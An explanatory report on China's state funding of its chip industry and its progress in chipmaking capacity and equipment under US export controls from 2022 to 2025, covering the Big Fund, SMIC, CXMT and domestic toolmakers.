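# China's State Push for Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency Under US Export Controls, 2022–2025

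## What did the US controls cut off, and how did Beijing pay for its response?

China's push for semiconductor self-sufficiency is a state programme to make domestically the chips and chipmaking equipment that the country has long bought abroad. It began in 2014 and became far more urgent in October 2022, when the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own rules in 2023. The Chinese government responded by buying shares through a national investment fund, granting tax relief, and pressing companies to buy Chinese equipment, while cities and provinces also provided money. Two of the main recipients of this support are SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), and the memory maker CXMT.

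### How an AI chip is made

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. Engineers lay out its billions of transistors with specialised software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. A mask maker then copies each layer onto a photomask, a quartz plate that works as a stencil. Nvidia owns no chip factory, or fab, so it sends its designs to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei also used TSMC until US rules ended the arrangement in 2020, and then turned to SMIC.

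In the fab, machines build up the circuit on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. They deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, print a pattern through the mask, etch away the film the resist leaves exposed, and repeat the process for the next layer. An advanced chip takes hundreds of steps and about three months. The finished wafer holds several dozen large dies, the rectangles of silicon that become chips. The yield is the share of dies that work. When the controls began, five companies made most of the machines for advanced production: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands.

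Lithography, the step that prints a chip's patterns, limits how small its features can be. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines send 193-nanometre light through a film of water. One exposure is too coarse for the finest layers of chips made with the process generation labelled 7nm, so the fab splits the pattern among several masks and exposes the same layer several times. Each pass takes machine time and must line up with the last to within a few nanometres, so costs rise and yield tends to fall. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can often print such a layer in one pass. Only ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to export one to China.

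An accelerator also needs memory beside it, or the processor sits idle waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of DRAM chips with thousands of vertical connections. In 2022 nearly all of it came from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Packaging, the last stage, joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base. China had large packaging companies, but TSMC led in the dense packaging that AI chips require.

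### The controls, 2022–2025

The restrictions came in five main steps.

- **7 October 2022:** the US Commerce Department required licences for sales to China of top AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of tools for making advanced logic and memory chips.
- **July and September 2023:** Japan put 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment under licence, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines.
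- **17 October 2023:** Washington rewrote its chip thresholds to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first ones.
- **2 December 2024:** the controls reached HBM, along with more types of tools, and 140 more organisations went onto the Entity List, the US register of those to which controlled goods may go only under licence.
- **January 2025:** under the "foundry rule", a foundry has to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the customer, or the way the chip leaves packaging, shows otherwise.

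China's push for chip self-sufficiency predates the US controls, and by 2022 its system for funding the industry was already eight years old. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its outline for the chip industry in 2014, as 环球网's *官宣!国家大基金三期成立,AI相关芯片或成为新的投资重点* recounts, and the Made in China 2025 plan set a target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency the following year. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that demand shifted after 2022, when Chinese chip buyers began to fear losing their suppliers and gave in to official pressure to buy local, which they had resisted for decades because foreign products were better.

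### The Big Fund

Beijing's funding centres on the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. The fund buys shares in chip companies rather than giving them grants. It sometimes takes seats on their boards, and it expects to sell its shares eventually.

The first phase, set up in September 2014, raised 138.7 billion yuan and went mainly into manufacturing. It finished investing in May 2018. The second followed in October 2019 with about 204 billion yuan and also invested mainly in fabs. *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), a digest of Chinese press reports by the Taiwanese market researcher TrendForce, gives the second phase's largest single investment as $1.5 billion in SMIC. The two phases together hold more than 23 per cent of YMTC, the leading Chinese maker of flash memory, and the second holds about 8.7 per cent of CXMT.

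Big Fund III was registered on 24 May 2024. Its capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), from 19 state investors, slightly exceeds that of the first two phases combined. The shares below come from TechNode and 鄒's Cailian Press report, *商業銀行首度亮相!六大行出資1140億元入股大基金三期*, which draw on the company register and the banks' announcements. The sums are calculated from those shares.

| Investor | Share | Subscription (billion yuan) |
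|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance | 17.44% | 60 |
| China Development Bank Capital | 10.47% | 36 |
| Shanghai Guosheng Group | 8.72% | 30 |
| ICBC, Agricultural Bank, Bank of China, China Construction Bank | 6.25% each | 21.5 each |
| Bank of Communications | 5.81% | 20 |
| Postal Savings Bank | 2.33% | 8 |
| Ten other state investors | 30.23% | 104 |

The six commercial banks contributed 114 billion yuan, a third of the total. No commercial bank had taken part in the earlier phases. A change in bank regulation made it easier for them. Regulators multiply each asset by a risk weight to work out how much of its own capital a bank must hold against it. From January 2024, the weight fell from 400 to 250 per cent for shareholdings that serve state policy and have the State Council's special approval. People in the industry told 鄒 that the Big Fund should qualify. If a bank must hold capital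 equal to 8 per cent of its weighted assets, the lower weight reduces the capital it needs for a 21.5 billion yuan stake from 6.9 billion to 4.3 billion yuan.

### How much of the 344 billion has reached chip companies

As far as anyone can trace, very little of Big Fund III's 344 billion yuan in registered capital has been invested in companies. Registered capital is the amount shareholders have promised, and paid-in capital is the part they have transferred. Invested money is what the fund or one of its sub-funds has paid for shares in a company. Press reports often confuse the three. In the week the fund was registered, Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024) described China as "pumping another 344 billion yuan" into it. The Taipei Times (2024) described the Finance Ministry's 60 billion yuan as paid-in capital, but that figure is the ministry's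 entire subscription, 17.44 per cent of the 344 billion.

In its *Announcement on External Investment*, dated 27 May 2024, Bank of China promises to pay its 21.5 billion yuan within ten years of the fund's establishment. ICBC's *Announcement on External Investment* has the same terms. Neither bank published a payment schedule, but equal annual instalments would be 2.15 billion yuan from each. A revised Company Law with much shorter payment deadlines took effect five weeks after the fund was registered, and both banks warned investors that the ten-year arrangement was subject to official approval.

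The China correspondent Bork writes in *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry* that the fund will provide support over the next 15 years, a figure common in coverage of the launch. Neither bank's announcement contains that figure, and the only period in either is the ten years for payment.

A layer of investment vehicles sits between Big Fund III and the companies. On 31 December 2024 the fund became the main investor in Guotou Jixin, a partnership for equipment and materials with 71.07 billion yuan, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Invested in Lithographic Material Related Company* (2025). A sister partnership, Huaxin Dingxin, has about 93 billion. Li's *China's Big Fund Phase 3* reports that the fund launched with an "investment" of 160 billion, which is roughly the sum of the two. A third vehicle, for AI, followed in January 2025, with registered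 capital of 60.06 billion from Big Fund III and a Shanghai state asset manager, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. The three total about 224 billion yuan, but this is capital assigned from one state vehicle to another, and that step alone gives chipmakers no money.

The deals were modest for a long time. Huaxin Dingxin had disclosed two by August 2026, according to TrendForce's summary of the Chinese trade site ijiwei. It paid 300 million yuan for 31.58 per cent of Tiansui Xinyuan, which owns image-processing designs for cars, and took 18 per cent of a packaging company in Hefei. Guotou Jixin was more active, buying a quarter of Nantong Crystal, which makes synthetic quartz for photomasks, and putting 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, whose machines bond chips into stacks, a technique for making HBM. The AI vehicle had backed at least three chip designers.

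The Tuojing Jianke deal is unusually well documented because the company's parent, the listed toolmaker Piotech, had to explain it to shareholders. In 拓荆科技's *关于向控股子公司增资暨关联交易的公告* (2025), Guotou Jixin offers up to 450 million yuan for 12.71 per cent and the right to nominate one of three directors. If the subsidiary later sells shares for cash at a lower price, the fund can claim extra shares to make up the difference. The round totalled 1.04 billion yuan. Piotech matched the fund's 450 million, though 271 million of that was an existing loan converted into shares.

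The two deals for which ijiwei gives a price total 750 million yuan, about 0.2 per cent of the fund's registered capital of 344 billion yuan. This total is a minimum, because most of the disclosures give no price. Even so, the 344 billion yuan should not be read as money the industry has already received.

The pace picked up in the autumn of 2026. *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (每日经济新闻, 2026) shows Huaxin Dingxin taking 15 per cent of a new Wuxi fab company that belongs to Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese foundry. The company has registered capital of $4.17 billion, so the stake would be worth about $625 million once fully paid, roughly ten times the Tuojing Jianke deal. The Wuxi plant is a 300mm fab for speciality processes, much like what the first two phases paid for. This complicates a popular account of phase III, which ijiwei still gave in August, that the fund had turned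 away from mature fabs towards packaging, tools and AI chips.

### Cities and provinces

Local governments mostly buy shares too, often in a single factory rather than the company that runs it. In Wuxi, a local investment company took 20 per cent of the same Hua Hong venture. In 2021, Shenzhen and SMIC agreed on a $2.35 billion fab for 28nm and older chips, in which a city investment company would hold up to 23 per cent. Hefei went further and in effect founded a company. In 2017, its state investment arm agreed to raise four-fifths of an initial 18 billion yuan for a DRAM project, with the chip designer GigaDevice raising the rest. The project became CXMT, which filed for a stock-market listing in December 2025. Its prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), still gives an address in a Hefei industrial park.

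By selling stakes in a factory, a chipmaker can build with outside money and keep control. SMIC's main plant company in Beijing, SMNC, shows how the investors can later exit. It dates from 2013, and outside shareholders came to own 49 per cent of it. 中芯国际's *发行股份购买资产暨关联交易报告书* (2026) lists them as the first Big Fund and four Beijing investment bodies. *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) reports that SMIC bought them out in June 2026 entirely with 547 million new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan, a record for Shanghai's Star Market. The state investors swapped a holding that was hard to sell for listed shares, and SMIC gained the right to all of the plant's future profit.

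Shanghai invests largely through funds that invest in other funds. In January 2026 the city picked 17 sub-funds from 53 applicants, four for chips and the rest for biomedicine and AI. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026), 4.71 billion yuan of planned investment would support funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion yuan. Counting the larger figure as public spending would overstate the city's contribution nearly fivefold. Shanghai also has a dedicated chip fund, now in its third generation. TrendForce's *Shanghai IC Fund III Reportedly Expands 11-Fold to RMB 6B* (2026) reports that the fund had raised its registered capital from 0.5 billion to 6 billion yuan by February 2026.

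Grants are easier to trace because listed companies must report them. SMIC booked about 1.95 billion yuan of government grants in 2022, around 4 per cent of its revenue, and the 190 or so chip companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges reported about 12 billion yuan between them. These grants were substantial, but small compared with the equity funding.

Tax relief is national policy, but local offices handle the applications. Since 2023 companies in chip design, production, packaging, equipment and materials have been able to claim an additional 15 per cent on the value-added tax they pay to suppliers, so a firm that has paid 100 yuan can deduct 115 from the VAT it owes. Companies must apply each year, and the industry ministry's notice for 2025 (工业和信息化部, *关于开展2025年度享受增值税加计抵减政策的集成电路企业清单制定工作的通知*, 2025) requires even those on the previous year's list to submit their evidence again. Some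 support goes to chip buyers. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on domestic processors, which use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work.

Estimates of total funding vary because they count different things. CSIS cites $150 billion in public funding since 2014, without a breakdown. The first two Big Fund phases raised less than $50 billion, so most of that total must be local money, grants, tax relief or phase III commitments not yet paid out. 环球网 reports that the first phase drew in more than 500 billion yuan from local funds and private equity, and the second nearly 600 billion from other investors. Those sums include private capital, so they can't simply be added to the public total. New sources of funding also keep appearing. In July 2026 the insurer China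 Life planned to supply 4.999 billion yuan of a 5 billion yuan chip fund, according to *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (Li, 2026). This money is hard to classify as public or private because the insurer is state-controlled but invests its policyholders' premiums.

### Waste, corruption and the case for state money

The best-known failure is HSMC, a Wuhan start-up that won a district government's backing for a 128 billion yuan foundry project. The foundry never went into production, and the district took over the company in late 2020. In July 2022, three months before the first US controls, the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, a former president of Sino IC Capital, which manages the fund's money. In a related case, a court gave Zhao Weiguo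 a suspended death sentence in May 2025 for embezzlement and other crimes. Zhao had chaired Tsinghua Unigroup, a conglomerate whose chip subsidiaries the fund had financed.

These cases don't show what share of the money was misspent. Bork calls the fund a "scattergun strategy" with some hits and some misses, which is probably fair but would also describe most venture capital. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund III’ Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024) raises a sharper concern, that the fund's investors want returns while many chip manufacturers struggle to make a profit. The third phase has fewer local state investors and more central planning than its predecessors, which may reduce duplication between cities but won't stop central planners from choosing bad investments.

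Defenders reply that private investors would never have waited long enough. *长钱长投 精准灌溉 资本赋能集成电路产业升级突围* (王 and 张, 2025) gives the example of Centec, a maker of network-switch chips that began in Suzhou in 2005 with $1 million from the investment company now called Oriza, when large foreign companies controlled the market. Chip companies have since made the same argument. In June 2026 a group led by CXMT set up a 3.91 billion yuan fund for research that short-term venture capital will not finance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*. A Shanghai state fund holds 20 per cent of it and an Alibaba affiliate holds about 10 per cent.

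A list of survivors is weak evidence for this because it leaves out the firms that took state money and failed. Individual deals are more informative, though the evidence from them is mixed. Tuojing Jianke, the maker of chip-stacking tools, had no revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and appraisers valued its net assets at about 222 million yuan. Guotou Jixin accepted a valuation of 2.5 billion yuan, based almost wholly on forecasts of future earnings. Many private investors would have hesitated. Yet Piotech and its employees bought in at the same price, and two Piotech officials with links to the fund's manager abstained from the company's vote on the deal, a notable precaution after 2022.

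Guotou Jixin's July 2026 purchase fits the defence less well. The fund took a stake in Shenyang Zhengxin, a holding company that controls Compart, a Singapore-based supplier of gas-flow parts for chipmaking tools. 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026) reports that Compart already had more than 70 per cent of the world market for one of its components. A listed Chinese parts maker and its co-investors had put up 2.17 billion yuan to buy control, and a bank had lent another billion. They closed that deal 14 months before the state fund invested.

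## How much capacity did SMIC and CXMT add, and what limited it?

SMIC's total capacity grew by almost half between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Most of its capacity is for mature chips, made at 28nm or older nodes, which go into cars, display panels and household electronics. Estimates of the share used for 7nm AI chips range from 4 to 10 per cent.

### SMIC's expansion

SMIC reports capacity in 8-inch wafers per month (wpm) and counts each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 8-inch wafers, based on area. Estimates of 7nm capacity use 12-inch wafers, so the table gives both. The figures for 2022–2024 come from SMIC's annual results releases: SMIC (2023), SMIC (2024) and SMIC (2025). For 2025, the capital spending and capacity figures come from KrASIA's *SMIC posts revenue growth in Q4 as expansion weighs on margins*, and the rest come from SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026).

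| Year | Revenue ($bn) | Capital spending ($bn) | Year-end capacity (8-inch wpm) | Same capacity in 12-inch wpm | Average utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.27 | 6.35 | 714,000 | 317,000 | 92% |
| 2023 | 6.32 | 7.47 | 805,500 | 358,000 | 75% |
| 2024 | 8.03 | 7.33 | 947,625 | 421,000 | 85.6% |
| 2025 | 9.33 | 8.1 | about 1,060,000 | about 471,000 | 93.5% |

From 2022 to 2025, SMIC spent about $29 billion on plant and equipment, against revenue of $31 billion. Few companies could sustain that without state investors like those that bought stakes in its factories. The spending also held down profits. Annual depreciation and amortisation rose from $2.3 billion to $3.8 billion, gross margin fell from 38 to 21 per cent, and return on equity was 3.3 per cent in 2025.

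SMIC kept expanding in 2023, although demand for chips had slumped worldwide and a quarter of its capacity was idle. Chinese customers later filled the new lines, and their share of SMIC's revenue rose from 69 per cent in the last quarter of 2022 to almost 86 per cent in 2025. Utilisation was still near 94 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026).

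Equipment shortages affected ordinary fabs too. In February 2023 SMIC postponed mass production at its new Beijing plant, Jingcheng, by one to two quarters because "bottleneck equipment" was late. The company planned to spend that year's budget mainly on mature capacity and buildings for new fabs.

SMIC publishes almost nothing about its 7nm lines. In its February 2023 release, it still advertised processes "from 0.35 micron to FinFET", the fin-shaped transistor it uses at 14nm and below. A year later it described its services only by wafer size, and none of the research projects it lists for 2025 is more advanced than 28nm. Almost everything known about its advanced production therefore comes from analysts, unnamed insiders, and engineers who take finished chips apart.

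### Making 7nm chips without EUV

SMIC began producing 7nm chips at its SN2 plant in Shanghai in July 2021, 15 months before the October 2022 controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The company had hoped to use EUV. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML was about to ship EUV machines to China in early 2020, and that SMIC planned to develop its process with European laboratories such as Imec in Belgium. The machines never arrived, so SMIC had to use immersion DUV instead.

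Optics limited what SMIC could print. The narrowest line a machine can print in a dense pattern is about k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25. With 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35, the minimum is about 36 nanometres. A line and the gap beside it therefore take up at least 72 nanometres, and in practice nearer 80. At 7nm, the tightest metal wires repeat about every 40 nanometres and the transistor fins about every 30, both below this limit.

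Fabs get around this in two ways. They can print every other line, etch it into the wafer, and then print and etch the missing lines with a second mask. Or they can print widely spaced lines, coat them with a thin film, and etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. Removing the original lines then leaves two thin walls of film for each one, which serve as the pattern for the next etch. Repeating the process gives four lines for each original line.

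A modern immersion machine exposes roughly 275 wafers an hour, so if a layer needs three exposures, the machine finishes only about 90 an hour. Each extra step can also ruin some dies. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1 per cent of the dies that reached them, about a quarter would be lost.

They also shift much of the work from lithography machines to machines that deposit, etch and inspect films, which helps explain a finding by CSIS. In December 2024, industry sources said SMIC had enough ASML immersion machines for 85,000 wafers a month at 14nm and below, yet it was producing only about 20,000 a month at 7nm. It was short of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. SMIC had stocked up on lithography machines before the Dutch restrictions of 2023, but the United States had already restricted many of the other tools. The shortage of inspection tools not only limited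 output but also made it harder for engineers to find defects and remove their causes.

SMIC reportedly got around the shortage by buying tools from other Chinese fabs. According to CSIS's sources, the chipmakers SiEn and Pensun and a Huawei fab in Dongguan had bought American equipment legally; SiEn and Pensun did so by telling the sellers they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14nm. SiEn and Pensun had too few customers to use all their equipment, and some of it never entered production. The parties negotiated a sale in late 2024 and completed it in early 2025. Moving such equipment to a 7nm line without a new licence would break US rules. No company has confirmed the transfer, but it would explain why SMIC expected to expand so quickly in 2025.

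### How many advanced wafers

Estimates of the added capacity differ by more than a factor of two, partly because they measure different things. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, forecasts capacity. *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* (Nikkei Asia, February 2026) relies on two people briefed on national plans.

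| Source | 12-inch wafers per month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | about 20,000 | SMIC's 7nm production in late 2024 |
| CSIS | 50,000 | SMIC's target for 7nm by the end of 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues | 45,000 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below, forecast for the end of 2025 |
| Nikkei Asia | under 20,000 | China's output of relatively advanced chips in early 2026 |

The bank UBS gives a range of 30,000 to 50,000, which falls between Nikkei's figure and SMIC's target. A fab can install machines months before it produces many wafers with them, so SMIC could have had capacity for 45,000 wafers while making fewer than 20,000.

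SMIC's accounts allow a rough check of these estimates. Going from 20,000 to 45,000 advanced wafers a month would have taken up half of all the capacity SMIC added in 2025, which is plausible if the relocated tools arrived. The higher estimates are harder to reconcile with SMIC's sales. TSMC's 7nm wafers have sold for about $10,000 each, and at that price even 20,000 a month would bring in $2.4 billion a year, a quarter of SMIC's revenue. Yet SMIC reports that its largest customer provided only 8 per cent of revenue in 2025, about $750 million, and CSIS calls Huawei SMIC's most important customer. Huawei may order through several companies or pay far less than TSMC's customers, so the sales figures don't disprove the higher estimates, but Nikkei's number is probably the better guide to SMIC's actual output at the end of 2025.

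Factory space was the next constraint. SMIC had earlier indicated that its two advanced Shanghai plants had room for a combined 85,000 wafers a month, split evenly, which would leave SN2 short of the 50,000 target. Three people told Nikkei Asia that SMIC was copying the Shanghai method at its Beijing plants. China aimed for 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, and one source spoke of adding another 500,000 by 2030. An executive at one of SMIC's foreign equipment suppliers doubted that output could rise so fast under the restrictions.

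SMIC has also moved beyond its original 7nm process, N+2. The successor, N+3, is an enhanced version meant to perform like 5nm. Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei uses N+3 for the Kirin 9030 phone processor and its latest Ascend AI chips. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dismantles chips, examined the Kirin 9030 in December 2025 and found N+3 less dense than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. N+3 is denser than N+2, but without EUV, SMIC must control the same repeated exposures even more tightly.

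Three people told Nikkei Asia that Hua Hong, long a maker of mature chips, had begun working on advanced production under pressure from central and local governments. One of them said that Huawei was giving technical help. Any 7nm output will need new lines, because the existing ones are full. Hua Hong Semiconductor, which had revenue of $2.4 billion in 2025, reported utilisation of 106 per cent that year, meaning it processed more wafers than its nominal capacity.

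### The dispute over yield

The number of chips those wafers provide depends on yield. A wafer holds about 80 dies the size of Huawei's Ascend 910B, which measures 666 square millimetres. A source told CSIS that about 20 per cent of them, or 16 per wafer, worked fully. In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two people, put the figure at close to 40 per cent. CSIS's industry sources said this was wrong, and CSIS suggests the newspaper's sources may have counted chips that work but perform below specification.

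Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−A×D), where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. This model fits TSMC's results well. CSIS gives a defect-free yield of 41.5 per cent for the Nvidia processor that TSMC made at 7nm in 2020, which has a die of 826 square millimetres. That implies about 0.11 defects per square centimetre. At that density, Apple's A12 phone chip, which is a tenth of the size, should yield about 91 per cent, and CSIS reports more than 90 per cent.

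For the Ascend die, a 20 per cent yield corresponds to 0.24 defects per square centimetre and a 40 per cent yield to 0.14. A 40 per cent yield would put SMIC close to TSMC's 2020 defect level at a time when SMIC lacked inspection tools. A phone processor of 110 square millimetres should yield about 77 per cent at 0.24 defects and about 86 per cent at 0.14. CSIS's range for SMIC's phone chips is 50 to 70 per cent, which is below both figures but closer to 77. The model is crude, since defects cluster and designers include spare circuits to replace faulty ones, but 20 per cent still looks more credible than 40 for early 2025.

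Yields have probably improved since, as they usually do when a fab processes more wafers, but there is no firm later figure. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (February 2026) cited a Chinese press report that poor 7nm yields were reducing SMIC's margins. SMIC blamed depreciation, which rose by $587 million in 2025, so the margin alone can't show whether yields were still poor.

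### CXMT

CXMT expanded faster in memory than SMIC did in advanced logic. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated CXMT's capacity at slightly more than 250,000 wafers a month and expected it to reach 300,000 by the end of the year. They also forecast 257,000 for 2026, just under 15 per cent of world DRAM production. The two forecasts are consistent only if the 2026 figure is average output rather than installed capacity. On either figure, CXMT was approaching the size of Micron, the third-largest DRAM maker.

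CXMT's share of the DRAM market is much smaller when measured by revenue. Its prospectus, using data from the research firm Omdia, gives it 3.97 per cent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2025. Counterpoint expected its share of shipments by volume to rise from 6 per cent at the start of 2025 to 8 per cent at the end. CXMT got fewer bits of memory from each wafer than its rivals because its process was less dense, and it sold cheaper products.

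That gap began to narrow as CXMT moved to DDR5, the current standard for memory in PCs and servers. Patel and colleagues considered CXMT only a couple of years behind SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and noted that it was winding down profitable production of the older DDR4. They attributed its progress to its engineers, staff hired from all three rivals, and help from foreign toolmakers. CXMT also had easier access to equipment than SMIC. It expected to join SMIC on the Entity List in December 2024 and bought years' worth of tools in advance, but the US government left it off.

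HBM has proved much harder to make. A manufacturer has to etch thousands of vertical holes through each DRAM die, fill them with metal, grind the die thin, and bond eight or more into a stack. One bad layer can spoil the stack, so if each of eight layers succeeds 95 per cent of the time, only two-thirds of the stacks work. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3, the generation Nvidia used in the H100, in June 2022. More than three years later, Patel and colleagues found that CXMT had shipped little HBM and still lacked the equipment to convert its ordinary DRAM lines. They expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT in 2026, few enough that memory would limit Chinese AI chip production more than SMIC's wafers would once Huawei's stock of foreign HBM ran out.

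Export controls explain part of the delay because they restrict the best machines for bonding the stacks. Patel and colleagues think that older bonders would work more slowly but add little cost, and that Japanese suppliers could still provide leading equipment for the vertical holes. Chinese packaging companies were also building their own stacking lines. If Patel and colleagues are right, the time needed to convert lines and raise yields delayed CXMT as much as the lack of any single machine.

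Adding capacity was expensive. CXMT lost about 32 billion yuan from 2022 to 2024, even as its annual revenue rose from 8.3 billion yuan to 24.2 billion. Because memory prices then surged, it forecast its first annual profit, for 2025. It listed on Shanghai's Star Market in July 2026. In its prospectus, it planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan to improve its production lines and fund research.

Patel and colleagues write that Big Fund III put $2 billion into CXMT, but the company's prospectus lists Big Fund II as the shareholder. The $2 billion is most likely the 14.56 billion yuan that Big Fund II committed in autumn 2023, before Big Fund III existed, to Changxin Xinqiao, a CXMT fab company in Hefei. CXMT has no controlling shareholder, and its largest, Qinghui Jidian, holds 21.67 per cent.

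### The 70 per cent target

China missed its target of meeting 70 per cent of its chip demand at home by 2025. Most estimates by value put the share between a fifth and a third. The research firm IC Insights calculated that factories in China produced 16.7 per cent of the chips sold there in 2021, and it forecast 21.2 per cent for 2026.

The estimates differ partly because they count different producers as Chinese. The 16.7 per cent includes the output of foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi. Companies headquartered in China accounted for 6.6 per cent. The estimates also define demand differently. Many imported chips leave the country inside phones and computers, and analysts who exclude them arrive at a smaller market and a higher domestic share.

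China came close to its self-sufficiency target in 2024 when measured by the number of chips rather than their value. According to official statistics, it produced 451 billion integrated circuits, imported 549 billion and exported 298 billion. That left about 702 billion for domestic use, and domestic output equalled 64 per cent of that figure. But this measure counts a power-control chip worth a few cents the same as an AI accelerator worth thousands of dollars, and China makes mostly cheap chips.

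CSIS reports that in February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, gave Xi Jinping a later date, telling him that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards self-sufficiency of over 70 per cent by 2028. This goal covers the whole semiconductor supply chain, including the machines that SMIC and CXMT still had to buy abroad.

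## How far did Chinese toolmakers replace foreign equipment?

Fabs in China still spent most of their equipment money on foreign tools in 2025, and those purchases had risen sharply after the first controls. In October 2025 the bipartisan US House Select Committee on the CCP reported that these fabs had paid the five leading foreign toolmakers $38 billion for tools and services in 2024. That was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and 39 per cent of the five companies' worldwide revenue.

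### Why foreign purchases rose

All five sellers gave the committee sales figures for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, and the committee assumed these were accurate. Because the fiscal years end in different months, the 2024 total doesn't cover the same twelve months at every company. The committee was arguing for much wider export bans, which is a reason to treat its conclusions with more care than the companies' sales figures.

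China could buy more foreign equipment because most of it remained on sale. The United States restricted more than three dozen types of tool for the whole of China, but it restricted many others only for named companies. The Dutch restrictions of 2023 covered ASML's three best immersion machines, but Chinese orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The older model can also make 7nm chips, though less efficiently, and it needed a US licence only for certain advanced fabs. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.

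The rules also bound American companies more tightly than their competitors. Between 2022 and 2024 Applied Materials, Lam and KLA cut their combined sales to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list by 56 per cent, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron, which usually needed no US licence, sold such companies $4.2 billion of equipment in 2024.

Chinese chipmakers bought equipment early because they feared further controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, argues that they were stockpiling. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, a maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, so many machines were probably still waiting to be installed. Later sales are consistent with stockpiling. China provided 36 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2024 but about 16 per cent in the first half of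 2026, according to Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. ASML's growth elsewhere may account for some of the fall.

### The home market

Chinese toolmakers grew from a very small base. The Select Committee estimates that their share of the Chinese equipment market rose from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023. For 2023, Allen estimates 9.6 per cent and the research firm Bernstein estimates 15 per cent.

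Chinese tools made up about 23 per cent of what chipmakers in China spent on new equipment in 2025 and 35 per cent of the tools installed in their fabs, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). Both figures come from the Chinese trade site ijiwei. Caixin's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025) cites a Huatai Securities projection of the same 23 per cent. The share of spending is lower because the most expensive machines are still mostly foreign.

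The 35 per cent figure probably counts only tools installed during 2025. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, gives about 25 per cent for 2024. If both figures covered every tool in Chinese fabs, and a fifth of those tools were new in 2025, three-quarters of the new tools would need to be Chinese to raise the share by ten points.

In a 2026 CSIS paper, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell treat the 35 per cent as a market share and conclude that China beat its Made in China 2025 target of 30 per cent. But the 2015 roadmap set that target for equipment used at 20 to 14nm, where Chinese makers were only beginning to sell.

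### Naura, AMEC and the easier tools

Progress varies widely by type of tool. The table gives Chinese companies' share of world sales in 2025, from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026). An earlier study by their research centre at Georgetown University, CSET, names the main makers.

| Tool | Chinese share of world sales | Main Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
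| Planarisation (polishing the wafer flat between layers) | 12.6% | Hwatsing |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | Naura, AMEC, Mattson |
| Deposition | 9.8% | Naura, Piotech, AMEC |
| Lithography | 0.2% | SMEE |

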